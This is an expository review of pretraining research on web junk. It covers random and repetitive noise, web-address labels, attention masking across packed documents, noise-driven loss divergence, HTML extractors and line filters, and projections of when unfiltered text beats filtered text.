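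The models kept adjusting their parameters to fit facts they would rarely or never see again, and this slowed their learning of the useful ones. Less training on useful text cannot explain the fall to one-twentieth, because the amount of useful text was the same. The junk would not hurt an ideal model much either. By the calculation above, it would lose at most 2.1 nats on a whole biography.

Longer training recovered much of the loss, but less than the last column suggests. That column compares every result with a model trained without junk at 100 appearances, and such a model stores about twice as much after 1,000. At 1,000 appearances, a model trained with random junk therefore stores roughly two-fifths of what it would have stored without any.

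The marker helped even though the model started with no information about its meaning. In training, the model only had to learn that the facts after this token came up again and the others did not. In the ideal calculation, the marker makes the first token enough to distinguish the two kinds of document.

Cookie notices and menus resemble the repetitive junk, since the same few phrases recur across many pages. This suggests that they use little of a model's capacity for facts, although models do memorise text they see often. The random junk is more like a page of one-off details, such as the product serial number that Allen-Zhu and Li give as an example. The experiment is also much more extreme than a cleaned corpus for a major language, where audits found that perhaps one document in ten was mostly junk.

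### Web addresses as source markers

A web page's address is a ready-made marker. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document for the first 90% of training, but did not train the model to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the domain names out so that the model would also work without them. Skipping this last stage lowered scores sharply, from 44.1% to 28.8% on one science test.

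A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with web addresses on 160 billion tokens from the DCLM dataset averaged 56.7% over ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. Gao and colleagues also found gains for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters and on two other datasets, C4 and RefinedWeb, but they ran each experiment only once. Replacing the addresses with meaningless codes also worked, and they concluded that the main benefit comes from grouping documents from the same source.

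After training, the model linked web addresses with the kind of text found on those sites. On a test of common-sense questions, given no worked examples, it scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when it began with the address of the message board 4chan. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's output less toxic.

Other types of label have given mixed results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reported that full web addresses let a model match 100 billion tokens of ordinary training after 60 billion, while quality scores and topic labels did not speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) used the same set-up with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that the labels had been too coarse. A quality score with three levels gave no benefit, but a score at least ten times finer sped up training as much as web addresses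 did. Average final scores rose modestly, from 46.7% to 47.3% with the finer quality score and 47.7% with the full address. Combining the two brought no further benefit.

Fan and colleagues also tested the parts of the address separately. The average was 47.2% with only the domain and 46.9% with only the part after it, so both seem to contribute. The part after the domain often briefly summarizes the page, so some of the benefit may come from a hint about the subject and be unrelated to junk. None of these experiments varied the amount of junk to test this.

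Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages generated by formal grammars, where the hidden source of each text was known exactly. When prompts were short, models trained with labels were worse at inferring the source and performed worse on the tasks. When prompts were longer, they could infer the source as well as models trained without labels, and they did better on the tasks. A model that always receives a label has less need to learn to recognise the source from the text itself.

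A web address can help a model tell a spam site from a gardening magazine, but because it applies to the whole page, it can't show where a French warning begins inside one of the magazine's articles.

### Unrelated text in the context

A model predicts each token from the ones before it, using attention, which weighs the earlier tokens by their relevance. When several documents are packed into one training sequence, the model can also attend to earlier, unrelated documents. Developers can prevent this with a mask that limits attention to the current document.

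*Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) compared four arrangements of the same documents. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 150 billion tokens of web pages, books, code and other text. Three arrangements packed documents at random, by source or by similarity, and allowed attention across them. The fourth used a mask to block that attention. The table gives the average perplexity on new documents and the percentage of factual questions the models answered correctly from memory, for sequences of 2,048 and 8,192 tokens.

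| Arrangement | Perplexity, 2,048 | Perplexity, 8,192 | Correct answers, 2,048 | Correct answers, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random documents | 9.17 | 9.07 | 10.3% | 8.0% |
| Same source | 8.83 | 8.85 | 11.1% | 7.9% |
| Similar documents | 8.55 | 8.29 | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| Masked | 8.41 | 8.08 | 11.6% | 11.0% |

Unrelated context did measurable harm. For the shorter sequences, masking it lowered perplexity on C4's web text from 13.9 to 13.2, a reduction of 0.05 nats per token. On computer code, the reduction was 0.26 nats per token. The effect on factual questions was largest in the longer sequences, which hold more unrelated text. Masking slowed training by only 4%. Some of its advantage in perplexity may come from the test, because Zhao and colleagues tested the models on each document alone, which is also how the masked model saw documents in training.

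Later experiments mostly agree. *KORMo* (2025), an account of building a Korean model, reports average benchmark scores of 44.5% with the mask and 43.4% without. That test used only English text, and its developers note that the best way to handle document boundaries in multilingual training still needs study. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) also found better performance with the mask, and Gao and colleagues found that it also made training a 1.6-billion-parameter model 25% faster. The training system in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) masks attention between documents and leaves the first token of each new document out of the loss, so the model is not trained to predict how an unrelated document will begin.

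Attention across documents can help when they are related. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that masking this attention worked best for ordinary, unrelated documents, but allowing it helped with related ones, such as news articles on the same event, when the model saw the data several times. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) found that models needed more documents to finish learning when they could attend across packed documents, and that a mask removed the difference. Its explanation is that neighbouring documents gave the model richer contexts to learn from, so slower learning is not always a sign of harmful distraction.

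These results are only indirect evidence about junk inside a page. A packed document is long and usually follows a boundary marker, whereas the French warning on the gardening page is nine words long and unmarked. Masking does not help with the warning, because the warning is in the same document as the article.

Guo and colleagues scattered random tokens through clean text and measured how much of each random token's attention went to earlier random tokens. In models trained with 30% noise, this share grew during training, which suggests that the models were using earlier noise when predicting later noise.

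Before normal training, Guo and colleagues warmed up some models for 500 steps on sequences generated by 1,000 small neural networks with random settings. The sequences look like noise but contain patterns that span many tokens. At the start of normal training, these models had more attention between corrupted tokens than models without the warm-up, but within 2,000 steps they had less, and it stayed lower. With 50% noise, the warm-up reduced the final loss on clean text from 3.818 to 3.761.

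It also reduced the loss from 3.627 to 3.603 without noise, so resistance to noise is only part of the benefit. The attention measurements are correlational, so they do not establish that attending to noise causes the higher loss.

### Noise that makes training diverge

Training diverges when the loss climbs and does not come back down, which can waste an expensive run. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, tested whether noise can cause this. They added random tokens to part of the training data for Meta's Llama 4 and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. None of the runs on clean data diverged.

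Noise made training runs diverge, and how often they diverged depended on the type of noise. For a 540-million-parameter model trained on data with 55% noise, divergence became more common as the noise was drawn from fewer distinct tokens, from the full vocabulary of 200,000 down to five. It made little difference whether those five were common or rare in ordinary text. Inserting noise between the clean tokens caused more divergence than overwriting them.

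Zhang and colleagues inserted five different tokens into the text, the most disruptive combination, to test how the amount of noise and the size of the model affect divergence. At 540 million parameters, no runs diverged with 30% noise and all 20 did with 70%. Larger models diverged more often at the same noise level. Adding layers increased divergence much more than widening them did. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs with only 5% noise.

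This seems to conflict with Ru and colleagues' finding that even 20% noise did not make training collapse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to vocabulary, because Ru and colleagues drew their noise from the full set of tokens. The placement also differed, since Ru and colleagues added their noise at the end of the dataset and left the documents intact. Their models were also small, and Zhang and colleagues saw no divergence at a similar size until noise exceeded 30%.

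The failures were recognisable from the model's attention scores, which the model converts into weights on tokens. Very large scores can put almost all of the weight on a single token and make training unstable. After 1,000 steps, the largest scores exceeded about 1,800 in settings where noise caused divergence, and about 4,000 where too high a learning rate caused it. A developer could use this difference to decide whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate.

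Changing the model can also prevent the failures. QK-layernorm, which rescales the quantities from which the model computes attention scores, eliminated every divergence in the 540-million-parameter model, even with 70% noise. But it does not make noise harmless. In stable runs without QK-layernorm, more noise still meant a higher loss on clean text, and clean data gave the best results.

### How well do random tokens represent real junk?

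Zhang and colleagues used artificial noise because finding enough real random text in web crawls would take too much computation. The closest real counterparts to this noise are pages garbled by the wrong character encoding and strings such as hash codes, which use only digits and a few letters. Menus, cookie notices and adverts differ from it in ways that could make them either more or less harmful.

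Template text is easier to learn than random tokens. In the experiment by Ru and colleagues, the loss on random tokens fell very slowly because they have almost no pattern. A cookie notice that recurs on a million pages soon becomes predictable after its first few words, and from then on it causes only small changes to the parameters. Experiments with random tokens therefore probably exaggerate how much templates disturb training. The result for repetitive biographies also supports this conclusion.

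Fluent junk is harder for a model to recognise than a string of random tokens, which it can identify almost at once. A teaser for another story, for example, may be good English on a similar subject. The biographies are a better guide to the effects of fluent junk, because the useful and junk versions had the same form. The junk biographies did far more harm than random tokens. They are still a poor match for adverts, because they contain almost nothing except new facts to memorise.

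The experiments also often place noise differently from real page junk, which usually appears within documents as phrases or sentences. Ru and colleagues kept the noise separate from the documents, and Zhang and colleagues scattered single tokens through them. Guo and colleagues ran one test with a more realistic layout, replacing spans of 5 to 20 tokens inside otherwise clean text. These spans were about as long as the French warning, but the replacement tokens were again random. Guo and colleagues' warm-up lowered the final loss in this test too.

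They also tested the warm-up on real web text. They used an existing language model to score FineWeb documents by how hard they were to predict, then built one training set from the easiest third and another from the hardest. The harder set included a list of bank branches mixed with credit adverts, and a casino's events listing followed by unrelated boilerplate in several languages. The warm-up lowered the loss on both sets, and more on the harder one. This suggests that its benefit extends beyond random tokens, but the experiment did not measure how much the bank listings or the multilingual boilerplate harmed the models.

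## Does removing page furniture from English web text make better models?

Removing page furniture, meaning menus, notices, adverts and other text from a site's template, makes better English models, but most of the measured gain comes from using an extractor at all. Models trained on extracted text score 3 to 4 points higher on a broad set of tests than models trained on Common Crawl's WET text. A better extractor or a filter for single lines has usually added about a point or less, and two training runs on the same data can differ by that much. The choice of extractor matters far more for tables and code, because some extractors delete them along with the menus.

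### Raw text against extracted text

*DataComp-LM* reports the most direct test. It compares text taken from Common Crawl in three ways: from the WET files, with resiliparse and with trafilatura. Each version went through RefinedWeb's rule-based filters and was used to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens. The table gives two average scores. CORE covers 22 tasks, such as school science questions and sentence completion, and Extended covers 53. Both rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

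| Source of text | CORE | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| WET files | 20.7 | 12.2 |
| resiliparse | 24.1 | 13.4 |
| trafilatura | 24.5 | 12.5 |

On CORE, extraction adds 3.4 or 3.8 points, depending on the extractor. The team's best learned quality filter at this scale added 2.7, so moving from WET text to an extractor mattered at least as much as choosing documents with a classifier. On Extended, the gains are smaller, at 1.2 points for resiliparse and 0.3 for trafilatura. Extended is probably noisier, since the team picked the CORE tasks for giving a steady signal in small models.

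The 3.4-point difference between WET text and extracted text is unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues later trained three models on resiliparse text and three on trafilatura text at the same scale, changing nothing else between the repeats. On a revised version of CORE, the resiliparse models scored 28.5, 27.5 and 28.8 (standard deviation 0.7), and the trafilatura models scored 29.6, 27.7 and 28.5 (standard deviation 1.0). The difference between two single runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points (the square root of 0.7² + 1.0²). The gap between WET text and either extractor is about three times that, while the 0.4-point gap between resiliparse and trafilatura is well within it. Three runs per extractor give only a rough estimate of the variation.

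The most likely cause is that page furniture took the place of useful text. The average page is more than twice as long in WET form as after resiliparse. If filtering left that ratio unchanged, resiliparse would have kept less than half of the WET model's training text. This fits the experiments with random noise, where most of the harm came from noise displacing useful text.

The models may also have performed differently because they learned from partly different pages, as well as from different amounts of junk. RefinedWeb's filters discard pages with too many menu lines, so a page with a long menu could pass after extraction but fail in WET form.

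### Choosing between extractors

Which extractor developers use makes little difference to general test scores. Li and colleagues trained models on the three versions of DCLM that they had made with different extractors and identical filters. They also built a combined dataset from every page that passed the filters in at least one version. When several versions of a page passed, they preferred resiliparse's, then trafilatura's, then jusText's.

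| Extractor | Score, 1.4 billion parameters | Score, 7 billion parameters | Tokens left for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | 28.5 | 42.6 | 193 billion |
| trafilatura | 29.6 | 41.9 | 135 billion |
| jusText | 29.3 | 41.2 | 124 billion |
| All three combined | 29.2 | 43.1 | 283 billion |

Resiliparse scores lowest in the smaller model and highest of the single extractors in the larger one, which is what chance would produce. Li and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat runs of the larger model, but another of their experiments suggests that its scores are unstable too. When they deduplicated the combined dataset a second time, removing only 7 to 8% of the tokens, the score fell from 43.1 to 41.8. In a variant that picked among the surviving versions of each page at random, the same step raised the score from 41.3 to 44.1.

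The results differ when the text has not been filtered. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a data-cleaning system from the company BluBridge, compares extractors by training a 530-million-parameter model on each one's output. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks was 43.3% with trafilatura, 40.9% with resiliparse and 41.2% with Apex, the company's own extractor. Trafilatura also left about a third less English text than resiliparse, which fits its reputation for letting less boilerplate through.

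These are single runs, but a lead of more than two points is large for this kind of comparison. The filters applied after extraction may remove some of the same text, which would explain why Li and colleagues found no such lead. Results from an earlier BluBridge system, which used jusText, are consistent with this. It was ahead of DCLM straight after extraction but lost most of that lead once both systems had applied their rule-based filters. Gowtham and colleagues attribute the loss to their own filters, which they say discarded too many documents.

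The finished system uses Apex despite its lower score. On the same 10,000 archive files, Apex took 4.3 hours, compared with 47 for trafilatura, and kept 50% more English text. That can be a sensible trade for a developer with good filters and many pages to process.

### A language model as the extractor

A program that reads the text might do better than hand-written rules. Ma and colleagues tested this with MinerU-HTML, their small model for labelling blocks of a page. They first strip styling and scripts from each page, which cuts the average length from 44,706 tokens to 5,735. The software then restricts the model to labelling each block "keep" or "drop", so it cannot add text.

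Running even a small model on every page would take too much computation, so Ma and colleagues run it on one page from each of their groups of similar pages. They convert its labels into rules about positions in the HTML and apply those rules to the rest of the group, so the model processes only 0.4% of all pages. On the invented gardening site, this would remove the French plug-in warning if the page the model processed had a video player in the same position. If that page had no video, the rules might not cover the warning, and the model would never process a page that contains it.

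To test the effect on training, Ma and colleagues extracted text from two Common Crawl snapshots with MinerU-HTML and again with trafilatura. They filtered and deduplicated both versions in the same way, then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 62 billion tokens of each version and averaged accuracy over 13 benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | MinerU-HTML | trafilatura | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
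| General knowledge | 47.54% | 45.61% | 1.93 |
| Reasoning | 59.83% | 59.34% | 0.49 |
| Reading comprehension | 42.37% | 42.02% | 0.35 |
| All 13 | 50.82% | 49.74% | 1.08 |

Ma and colleagues report no repeat runs, but they do give scores at 15 checkpoints, which show how much a single model's score varies during training. The MinerU-HTML model scored 50.43% after 50 billion tokens, 49.61% after 55 billion and 50.64% after 59 billion. Those swings are nearly as large as the final gap of 1.08 points between it and the trafilatura model, which was very slightly ahead at 55 billion tokens. Averaged over all 15 checkpoints, the gap is about 0.7 points.

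The MinerU-HTML model led at the other 14 points, so a small real advantage is plausible. These leads are weaker evidence than 14 independent results would be, because all the scores come from the same two training runs, and a model that gets ahead early by chance may stay ahead.

*Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) seems to report this experiment again. It comes from the same laboratory and many of the same people, and its scores for both corpora match those of Ma and colleagues to two decimal places in every category. Independent experiments would be unlikely to agree on every score, so *Dripper* does not count as a replication. The descriptions do differ in places. Liu and colleagues give the model's size as 1 billion parameters and call the tests zero-shot (with no worked examples in the prompts), while Ma and colleagues list up to ten examples for most of the tests.

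The version of the extractor in *Dripper* is also more accurate. On the laboratory's benchmark of human-labelled pages, it scores an F1 of 0.88 for overlap with the correct text, compared with 0.82 for the version that Ma and colleagues describe, although the set of test pages changed slightly. The training scores are identical, so we cannot use them to judge whether more accurate extraction leads to a better model.

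The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of removing junk, because MinerU-HTML kept more text overall. Its documents were on average 1.16 times as long as trafilatura's. Ma and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-Chat-V3, compare 10,000 pairs of extractions, and estimate from the results that it would pick MinerU-HTML's version 72% of the time. Its choices closely followed length. MinerU-HTML won between 75% and 98% of comparisons when it had kept more text, and trafilatura usually won when it had kept more.

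This could mean that the extra text was mostly real content, as Ma and colleagues conclude, or that the judge favoured longer documents. Ma and colleagues did find pages where trafilatura had dropped much of the article, and others where it had kept adverts that MinerU-HTML removed. The gain in training could come from restoring the missing text or from removing the adverts.

### Content lost with the junk

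Stricter extraction loses content because some content looks like junk. A rule that removes blocks with few function words will remove computer code as well as menus. JusText, for example, would delete a ten-line script. Requiring fewer function words would keep the script, but it would also keep more menus.

Li and colleagues measured how much this harms models. They collected web pages that contained data tables and trained 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture of 20% table pages and 80% general web text, changing only the extractor for the table pages. They then tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables. They ran similar experiments with pages containing code, testing the models on short programming tasks in five languages. They introduced the code pages during the last stage of a long training run in one version and from the start in the other.

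| Extractor for the special pages | Table questions | Code, pages added late | Code, pages present throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special pages left out | 1.1% | 22.5% | 18.9% |
| jusText | 1.6% | 21.4% | 16.1% |
| trafilatura | 3.7% | 24.0% | 18.6% |
| resiliparse | 11.9% | 25.0% | 18.1% |

jusText usually deletes tables and leaves the text around them, so the table pages it processed were almost useless. Using it on code pages gave worse results than leaving those pages out. The gap of 8 to 10 points on tables is unlikely to be due to chance, even with one run per extractor. The differences between trafilatura and resiliparse on code are too small to rank them.

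The table result also held when Li and colleagues extracted the general text with trafilatura, so it did not depend on using the same extractor for both parts of the mixture. They also took an existing DCLM model that scored 5.0% on table questions and redid its final stage of training with resiliparse's table pages in the mixture. After they blended the new parameters with the old to protect its other abilities, the model scored 22.4%. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, scored 29.3% on the table questions even though it had about matched the original DCLM model on general benchmarks, so those benchmarks had shown little of the DCLM model's weakness with tables.

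Better formatting does not seem to explain the gain, because resiliparse formats tables poorly. It prints each row as text separated by spaces and sometimes runs columns together. On the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, which compares the structure of an extracted table with the original on a scale from 0 to 1, resiliparse scores 0.02, trafilatura 0.34 and MinerU-HTML 0.74. Of the two older extractors, resiliparse scores lower but produced a much better table model than trafilatura.

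This may be because trafilatura can lose the contents of table cells, even though it writes tidy Markdown, a simple formatting notation. In one example, a games wiki's table of moves, it kept only a few scattered entries, while resiliparse garbled some columns but kept the contents. The models trained on resiliparse text also did best when Li and colleagues presented the test tables in other formats, including Markdown. This suggests that untidy tables in the training text harm a model less than missing ones, although the extractors may also have treated the surrounding text differently.

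Whole pages disappear too. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, most of the pages that survived filtering did so with only one of the three extractors. At about a quarter of the sites with at least 50 surviving pages, 60% or more of those pages survived with just one extractor. Combining the output of all three produced 46% more tokens than resiliparse alone with the same filter settings. Looser settings for trafilatura and jusText raised the increase to 71%, but another round of deduplication reduced it to at most 58%.

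A developer could also get more text by keeping resiliparse and loosening its quality filter. In one comparison, that gave 650 billion tokens, about the same as the 662 billion from the combined dataset. The model trained on the loosely filtered text scored 47.1 on the revised CORE, and the model trained on the combined dataset scored 47.6, which is no real difference. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they scored 47.4% and 50.8% respectively. This suggests that some pages one extractor loses are better than those just below the filter's cut-off.

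The extra text improved general scores when training text was scarce but made no clear difference when it was plentiful. Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on 144 billion tokens while reducing the supply of web pages. With the smallest supply, training required 15 passes over the resiliparse text, and the model scored 30.8. The largest combined dataset required only 8.7 passes, and the model scored 33.5. With four times the supply, the resiliparse model scored 33.9 and the combined-dataset model scored 33.8.

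### Removing single lines

Some page furniture gets through any extractor, and developers can remove it line by line. Penedo and colleagues wrote their rules for RefinedWeb after looking through trafilatura's output. The rules delete any line that is mostly capital letters, contains only digits, has a single word or is a counter such as "3 likes". In lines of up to ten words, they also cut stock phrases such as "sign-in" at the beginning, "Read more..." at the end or "items in cart" anywhere.

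These rules can wrongly remove real content, as a strict extractor can. Suppose the 600-word gardening article included a list of 35 apple varieties, each a single word on its own line. The filter would count every one of those lines as junk. Together they would exceed the limit of 5% of the article's words, so the filter would discard the entire page.

Penedo and colleagues tested the line rules only in combination with the filters for whole documents. Together, these raised average accuracy on six tasks from 52.7% to 54.3% in a 1-billion-parameter model and from 57.4% to 58.2% in a 3-billion-parameter one. The same filters changed the smaller model's score by between −0.4 and +0.8 points when applied to four existing datasets. Penedo and colleagues note that the effect of a single rule may be too small to detect after training.

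Another approach is to delete repeated lines. The 2021 version of OSCAR did this, which removed about 55% of its text, while the main 2022 version kept them. Models with 1 billion parameters scored 55.0% when trained on the 2021 version and 52.7% when trained on the 2022 version. Copied pages, rather than template lines, could account for the whole gap, because the score for the 2022 version rose to 55.6% when Penedo and colleagues removed near-copies of documents and long repeated passages from it.

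Comparing lines only within a site should be more precise than looking for repeats across sites, as the RefinedWeb and FLUX systems do. A sentence on most pages of a gardening site is probably furniture, while one that appears on two unrelated sites may be a quotation. The template groups of Ma and colleagues come closest to comparing pages within a site, but they match page structure, not the wording of lines.

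One experiment on RefinedWeb helps explain why repeated text does harm. Penedo and colleagues found passages of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once, then either cut or masked them. A model can still read a masked passage as context, but it is not trained to predict it. Average accuracy on three tasks was 43.5% with the repeats left in, 45.8% with masking and 47.2% with cutting.

Masking gave about three-fifths of the benefit of cutting, so much of the harm seems to come from learning to predict the repeats. The rest probably comes from lost space, because masked passages still take up part of the training budget. These are single runs on an early version of the dataset. Passages this long are mostly licences, disclaimers and copied text, while menus and cookie notices are usually shorter.

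*FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) isolates line removal much better. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled 328,472 lines from FineWeb, which trafilatura and FineWeb's filters had already cleaned. After some corrections by hand, 86% of the lines counted as clean. The largest other groups were faulty formatting and writing errors (4.0% of all lines), bibliographic references (2.7%) and promotion or spam (2.2%). Navigation was only 1.0% and legal or administrative text 0.9%, so most of what the study went on to remove was not page furniture in the narrow sense.

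They used these labels to train a classifier, scored every line in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb, and made two cleaner versions, one with 8% of the text removed and one with 25% removed. They then trained a 124-million-parameter model five times on each version and on the original. They tested the models on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most plausible ending to a short passage from four choices. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so training on the smaller versions repeated some of the text.

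Models trained on both cleaned versions scored higher than the original model by more than the spread between repeat runs. Both reached the original's best score about 6,000 steps sooner, in roughly a third less time. The size of the improvement is unclear. Henriksson and colleagues report a gain of 0.1 points, with the cleaned models finishing at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the 0.1 were on that scale, the original model would have scored 0.21, below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the true gain must be much smaller.

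If the removed lines had merely wasted space, removing 8% of the text should have saved about 8% of the steps. The larger saving may mean that the lines did active harm, but it may also reflect how slowly the scores were rising by then, since a tiny improvement late in training can take thousands of steps. Henriksson and colleagues leave a comparison with random removal of the same amount of text for later work, so it is hard to say how much of the "25% less data" result is due to choosing the right lines. HellaSwag also favours the ordinary prose that the filter keeps. The filter might have lowered scores on a test about references or contact details.

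Gowtham and colleagues designed FLUX to delete bad lines instead of whole documents. They tested four versions, each time training a 530-million-parameter model on 10.6 billion tokens.

| Version | Tokens left after deduplication | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Web-address and language filters only | 42.4 billion | 41.76% |
| Document filters added | 23.4 billion | 44.24% |
| Line cleaning and another document filter added | 21.0 billion | 44.68% |
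| More line rules, no banned-word filter | 27.2 billion | 45.45% |

Line cleaning was added at the same time as a new document filter, and the last version also dropped a filter that had rejected documents for banned words, so neither gain can be attributed to line cleaning alone. The gains of 0.44 and 0.77 points come from single runs and are small enough to be due to chance. Token counts do not depend on chance in training, so the best argument for cleaning line by line may be that the final version kept 16% more text than the version with only document filters and scored no worse.

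## Do large models still need clean data?

With the computation developers use today, large models still learn more from filtered web text than from unfiltered text. This could change for a developer with a very large amount of computation relative to its supply of text. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found that large enough models, trained for long enough, reach a lower loss when trained on unfiltered web text than on any of five filtered versions.

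### Unfiltered text against five filters

Most filtering experiments fix the amount of training and compare the resulting models. Mohri and colleagues instead fixed the supply of web pages and looked for the lowest loss any model could reach with it, regardless of model size or training length. This was not feasible with all of Common Crawl, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DCLM's raw pool, which holds 240 trillion tokens of web text from before 2023. They then applied five filters from DCLM's pipeline to the sample.

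| Filter | What it keeps | Share left | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines, paragraphs or word sequences | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a language identifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
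| RefinedWeb rules | Documents that pass the three filters above and several similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| Full DCLM pipeline | Documents that also survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The models in the study had 15 million to 7 billion parameters. Runs that needed more tokens than their dataset held repeated the data. Mohri and colleagues measured average loss on three clean collections: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, a set of texts written by a language model.

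The smallest model did better when trained on four of the filtered datasets than on the unfiltered sample, and the gap showed no sign of closing even after 100 billion tokens. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample gave worse results at first but eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions, and this happened earlier in larger models. The lowest loss, 3.37 nats per token, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample. Results on three multiple-choice benchmarks were much noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

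Training on unfiltered text even led to better predictions of English than training on text that had passed the English filter. The filter had removed almost three-quarters of the sample, presumably in large part pages in other languages. It would also have removed some English pages, such as those full of names and numbers, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from text in other languages.

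Repetition probably explains much of the result. The unfiltered sample contains all the text in the filtered versions, so a model trained on it sees that text too. After 11 billion tokens of training, a model has gone through the unfiltered sample about 16 times, the RefinedWeb version 126 times and the full DCLM version almost 800 times. By then, removing a junk document only makes room for another repeat of a good one, whereas in ordinary filtering experiments it makes room for good text that the model has never seen.

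The full DCLM version may have been too small for a fair comparison, so Mohri and colleagues also tried 100 million tokens of DCLM text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered sample still produced better results with a large enough model and enough training.

### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues next added two kinds of artificial junk to the unfiltered sample. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and joined them in random order to make documents. For the second, they took real web documents from outside the sample and shuffled the words within each one.

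Both kinds raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model, but the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training, almost every mixture with shuffled documents gave a lower loss than the original sample alone. The exception was the mixture with the most shuffled text, eight times as much as original text. Its loss was still falling after 100 billion tokens, and Mohri and colleagues expect that it would also have dropped below the loss from the original sample.

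A shuffled document keeps some information. If an article about France loses its word order, "France" and "Paris" still occur close together, and a model can learn that they are related. Random strings contain no such information, and large models mostly learned to tolerate them. Adding a small amount of random strings (20% of the sample) lowered the loss slightly, perhaps because it reduced how much the model memorised the repeated text.

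This suggests that unfiltered text works better because filters remove useful text along with the junk. A filter might reject a forum thread about apple trees because every post ends with the same signature. A large model could learn about the trees and ignore the signatures. Deleting only the signatures might work even better, but Mohri and colleagues tested only filters that keep or reject whole documents.

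Some harm remained at the start of documents. When two-thirds of the documents were shuffled, the 330-million-parameter model had a lower average loss than the model trained without junk, but it did not have this advantage on the first token, before any text could show that the document was shuffled. A larger model would have the same problem. For an ideal model, the calculated extra loss is at most ln 3, or about 1.1 nats, over a whole document.

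### Why a larger model can tolerate more junk

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. A matrix has to predict outputs from inputs for several tasks, such as continuing clean text and continuing junk. Its rank, *r*, is the number of independent patterns it can store, which stands in for the size of a language model. Each task requires one pattern, and inputs from different tasks never overlap, so it is always possible to tell which task an input belongs to. The lowest average squared error is then

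σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ᵨ + noise.

Each σ (a singular value) measures how much one pattern contributes to the predictions. The values are ordered from largest to smallest, and ρ is the total number of patterns needed. The matrix has room for only the *r* most important patterns, and the sum is the error from leaving out the rest.

Suppose junk and clean text are two tasks with equally strong patterns and unrelated outputs. Their squared singular values then equal their shares of the data, say 7/8 for junk and 1/8 for clean text. A rank-1 matrix does best by storing the junk pattern, so it learns nothing about clean text. A rank-2 matrix stores both patterns, so the junk does no harm.

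This fits the earlier finding that junk biographies crowd out useful facts in models with limited capacity. But real language models are not linear, and junk inside an article, such as the French plug-in warning, is harder to separate.

### How much computation would it take?

Larger collections of text require disproportionately more training before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook the best result from text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules after about one pass through a 670-million-token sample. It took three passes with a sample of 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. The largest sample had 15 times as much text as the smallest but required about 150 times as much training. An 80-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook the filtered version on the smallest sample but not on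 the largest.

Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens in two ways. In one, they assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from the DeepSeek V4 model. In the other, they assumed four passes through the text, because earlier research had found that repeated text loses much of its value after about four passes. Both methods gave a crossing point near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations.

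Both estimates come to 10³⁰ operations but imply very different models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the first assumption gives a model with about 17 trillion parameters that goes through the text 42 times, while the second gives one with about 170 trillion parameters. The projection also goes far beyond the experiments. Reaching the crossing point for 1 billion parameters and 10 billion tokens took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a billionth of the projected amount.

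Current training runs are also far below the projected crossing point. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. That figure includes training after pretraining, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong. The other Claude models may have used more, and Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for the largest pretraining runs. The projected crossing point is 2,000 times that estimate and at least 10,000 times the figure for most Claude models.

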